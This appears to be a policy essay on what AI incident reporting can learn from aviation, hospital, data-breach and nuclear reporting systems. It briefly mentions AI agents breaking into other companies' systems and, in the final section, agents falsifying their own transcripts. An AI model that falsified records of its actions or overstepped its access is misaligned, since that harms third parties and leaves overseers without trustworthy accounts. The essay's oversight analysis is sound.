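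Some reporting systems capture nearly all incidents. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine industries for lessons about AI, cite an estimate that US authorities received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Bird strikes are fairly easy to recognise, and at least ten other systems supplement the main one. Many AI incidents are much harder to recognise. For example, an agent's reckless act can be hard to tell from an ordinary bug. Hospitals have a similar problem. They told HHS OIG that 20% of the events they missed were difficult to distinguish from the patient's underlying illness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

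Narrow definitions cause a different kind of gap. Several hospitals in the newer study required disclosure only after serious injury or death, a condition much like the one California applies to stolen model weights. Wei and Heim describe how some states' data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. American car makers likewise exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. One denied that a problem concerned safety and later recalled cars for it.

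A reporting duty can even make the underlying records worse. Wei and Heim cite research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods on companies that deliberately keep less documentation because they fear a lawsuit after a security breach. An AI law that demands reports but lets developers decide what to log would encourage them to do the same. Legal protection might help, since 72% of physicians in one survey said they would report more if courts couldn't obtain the reports, though they might not act as they said. Protecting reports while requiring companies to keep logs would reduce the fear of lawsuits and preserve the evidence.

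### Whether failures become rarer

The best numbers come from data breach reporting. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the encryption loophole.

Complaints are an indirect measure, because many victims never complain and some don't know how the thief got their details. States that tighten their reporting rules may also improve security in other ways. Still, this evidence is better than a single before-and-after count. The second result also makes the first more believable.

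Wei and Heim suggest that mandatory reporting may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, it could work even if nobody learned from the reports, as long as companies feared the consequences of filing one. California's AI incident reports may deter much less, because they are confidential and the penalties are small for a large developer. Their value would therefore depend more on officials reading them and warning others.

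Evidence of learning is harder to find. Dixon and Frase credit New York's mandatory hospital reports with helping to reduce operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. The state used its data to write new protocols in 2001, and these errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. But even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be more than a one-in-four chance of a difference at least this large between two successive years. The protocols may well have helped, but two years of counts are not enough to establish that they did.

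Since 1975, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over two million voluntary reports, which have alerted airlines and regulators to hazards that no other source had revealed. But nobody knows how many pilots saw a hazard and didn't report it, so the reports can't show how common a hazard is. Dixon and Frase quote a similar caution from the US agency that runs a voluntary database of patient safety events, which says its data "cannot be used to calculate the actual incidence or prevalence" of such events.

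Near misses would give researchers more events to study. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused no harm. By another estimate, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. No one has a comparable figure for frontier AI.

A good finding can also change nothing because nobody acts on it. HHS OIG's 2025 study ended with four recommendations to the federal health agencies, including shared definitions of patient harm. One was closed that November without being implemented, and the other three were still open in 2026. An AI investigation board's recommendations could also go unimplemented.

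### Why people report to some systems and not to others

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) owes much of its success to being run by NASA rather than by the airlines' regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes reporters' identities, and with some exceptions regulators can't use the reports to punish the people who submit them. Officials also involved the industry early in the system's design.

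The US railway regulator copied the arrangement, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Even with a neutral host and confidential reports, companies need to believe that taking part is worth the effort.

AI developers may behave more like the railways. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models and training data. Some aviation programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. The close cooperation that works for airlines and their regulator could give a few AI companies too much influence over their own regulator. A voluntary reporting system for AI could still be worth having, but the state shouldn't rely on it to learn of severe failures.

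Nuclear power offers a useful model for organising incident reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. It generally expects countries to have a national reporting system before joining the international one, so that local and national bodies can deal with minor events and pass on those others could learn from. An AI regulator could similarly let developers keep minor sandbox faults in their own registers and report to the state only those that reveal a wider weakness.

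In 2023, 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents, and some overlapped. Companies did the same work more than once, and analysts struggled to combine the results. A common form for reporting AI incidents would help to avoid these problems.

The public also needs somewhere obvious to report. In a European Commission survey of people who had reported faulty products, 81% told the shop or service provider and 26% the manufacturer, but only 10% told a government agency. Victims of an AI agent may similarly contact their own cloud provider first. The US Coast Guard runs a single reporting centre that accepts reports of everything from pollution to railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency. A similar centre for AI would spare victims from working out which law applied.

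Wei and Heim's case studies cover mainly American systems, and the paper doesn't compare the costs of reporting with its benefits. The systems that work well may also depend on conditions that no law can reproduce, a problem that railway reporting has faced.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Severe AI failures are rare, or at least rarely found. In earlier work, HHS OIG found that 27% of 780 sampled patients had been harmed, or about 210 cases. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems once in every million runs, researchers would need to review about 210 million runs to find as many cases. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no break-in as serious as the four it already knew about.

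Rare events also make it hard to tell whether a law works. Suppose an industry has four severe failures a year and a new law cuts this to two. Even if every failure were counted, researchers would need about 12 years of data from before the law and 12 years from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard.

A lesson about an airliner's probes can stay useful for decades because the aircraft can stay in service that long. A lesson about an AI model is likely to go out of date much sooner, since the developer may replace the model within months with one that behaves differently. Lessons about the developer itself should last longer. Microsoft's signing key was seven years old when hackers used it, and a company can keep using weak passwords and ignoring alerts through many generations of models.

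A developer that has kept the model checkpoint and the environment from an incident can rerun the same agent many times, changing one condition at a time. Air crash investigators can't send the same crew into the same storm again, and a hospital can't repeat an operation on the same patient to see whether the mistake recurs. Investigators can therefore learn more about the cause of a single AI incident than about that of a plane crash, if the records are good enough to recreate the incident.

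There are too few frontier developers for some of the best research designs. Kesari could compare states whose breach laws differed, because each law affected companies and consumers in many places. Frontier developers mostly work under the same few laws, and a company is unlikely to keep one set of logs for California and a worse set for everywhere else. If all of them improve in the same year, researchers will have no unaffected group to compare them with. One absent company also matters much more than in aviation, because it might be a fifth of the industry.

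The most important difference is that an AI agent may be able to change the record of its own behaviour. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, which the aircraft in the Air France crash couldn't do to its flight recorder. Medicine is a closer comparison than aviation, because hospital staff write the records of their own mistakes and may leave things out. HHS OIG dealt with part of this problem by checking incident reports against medical records, but the same hospitals kept both. The second record of an AI agent's actions has to be more independent than those medical records were.
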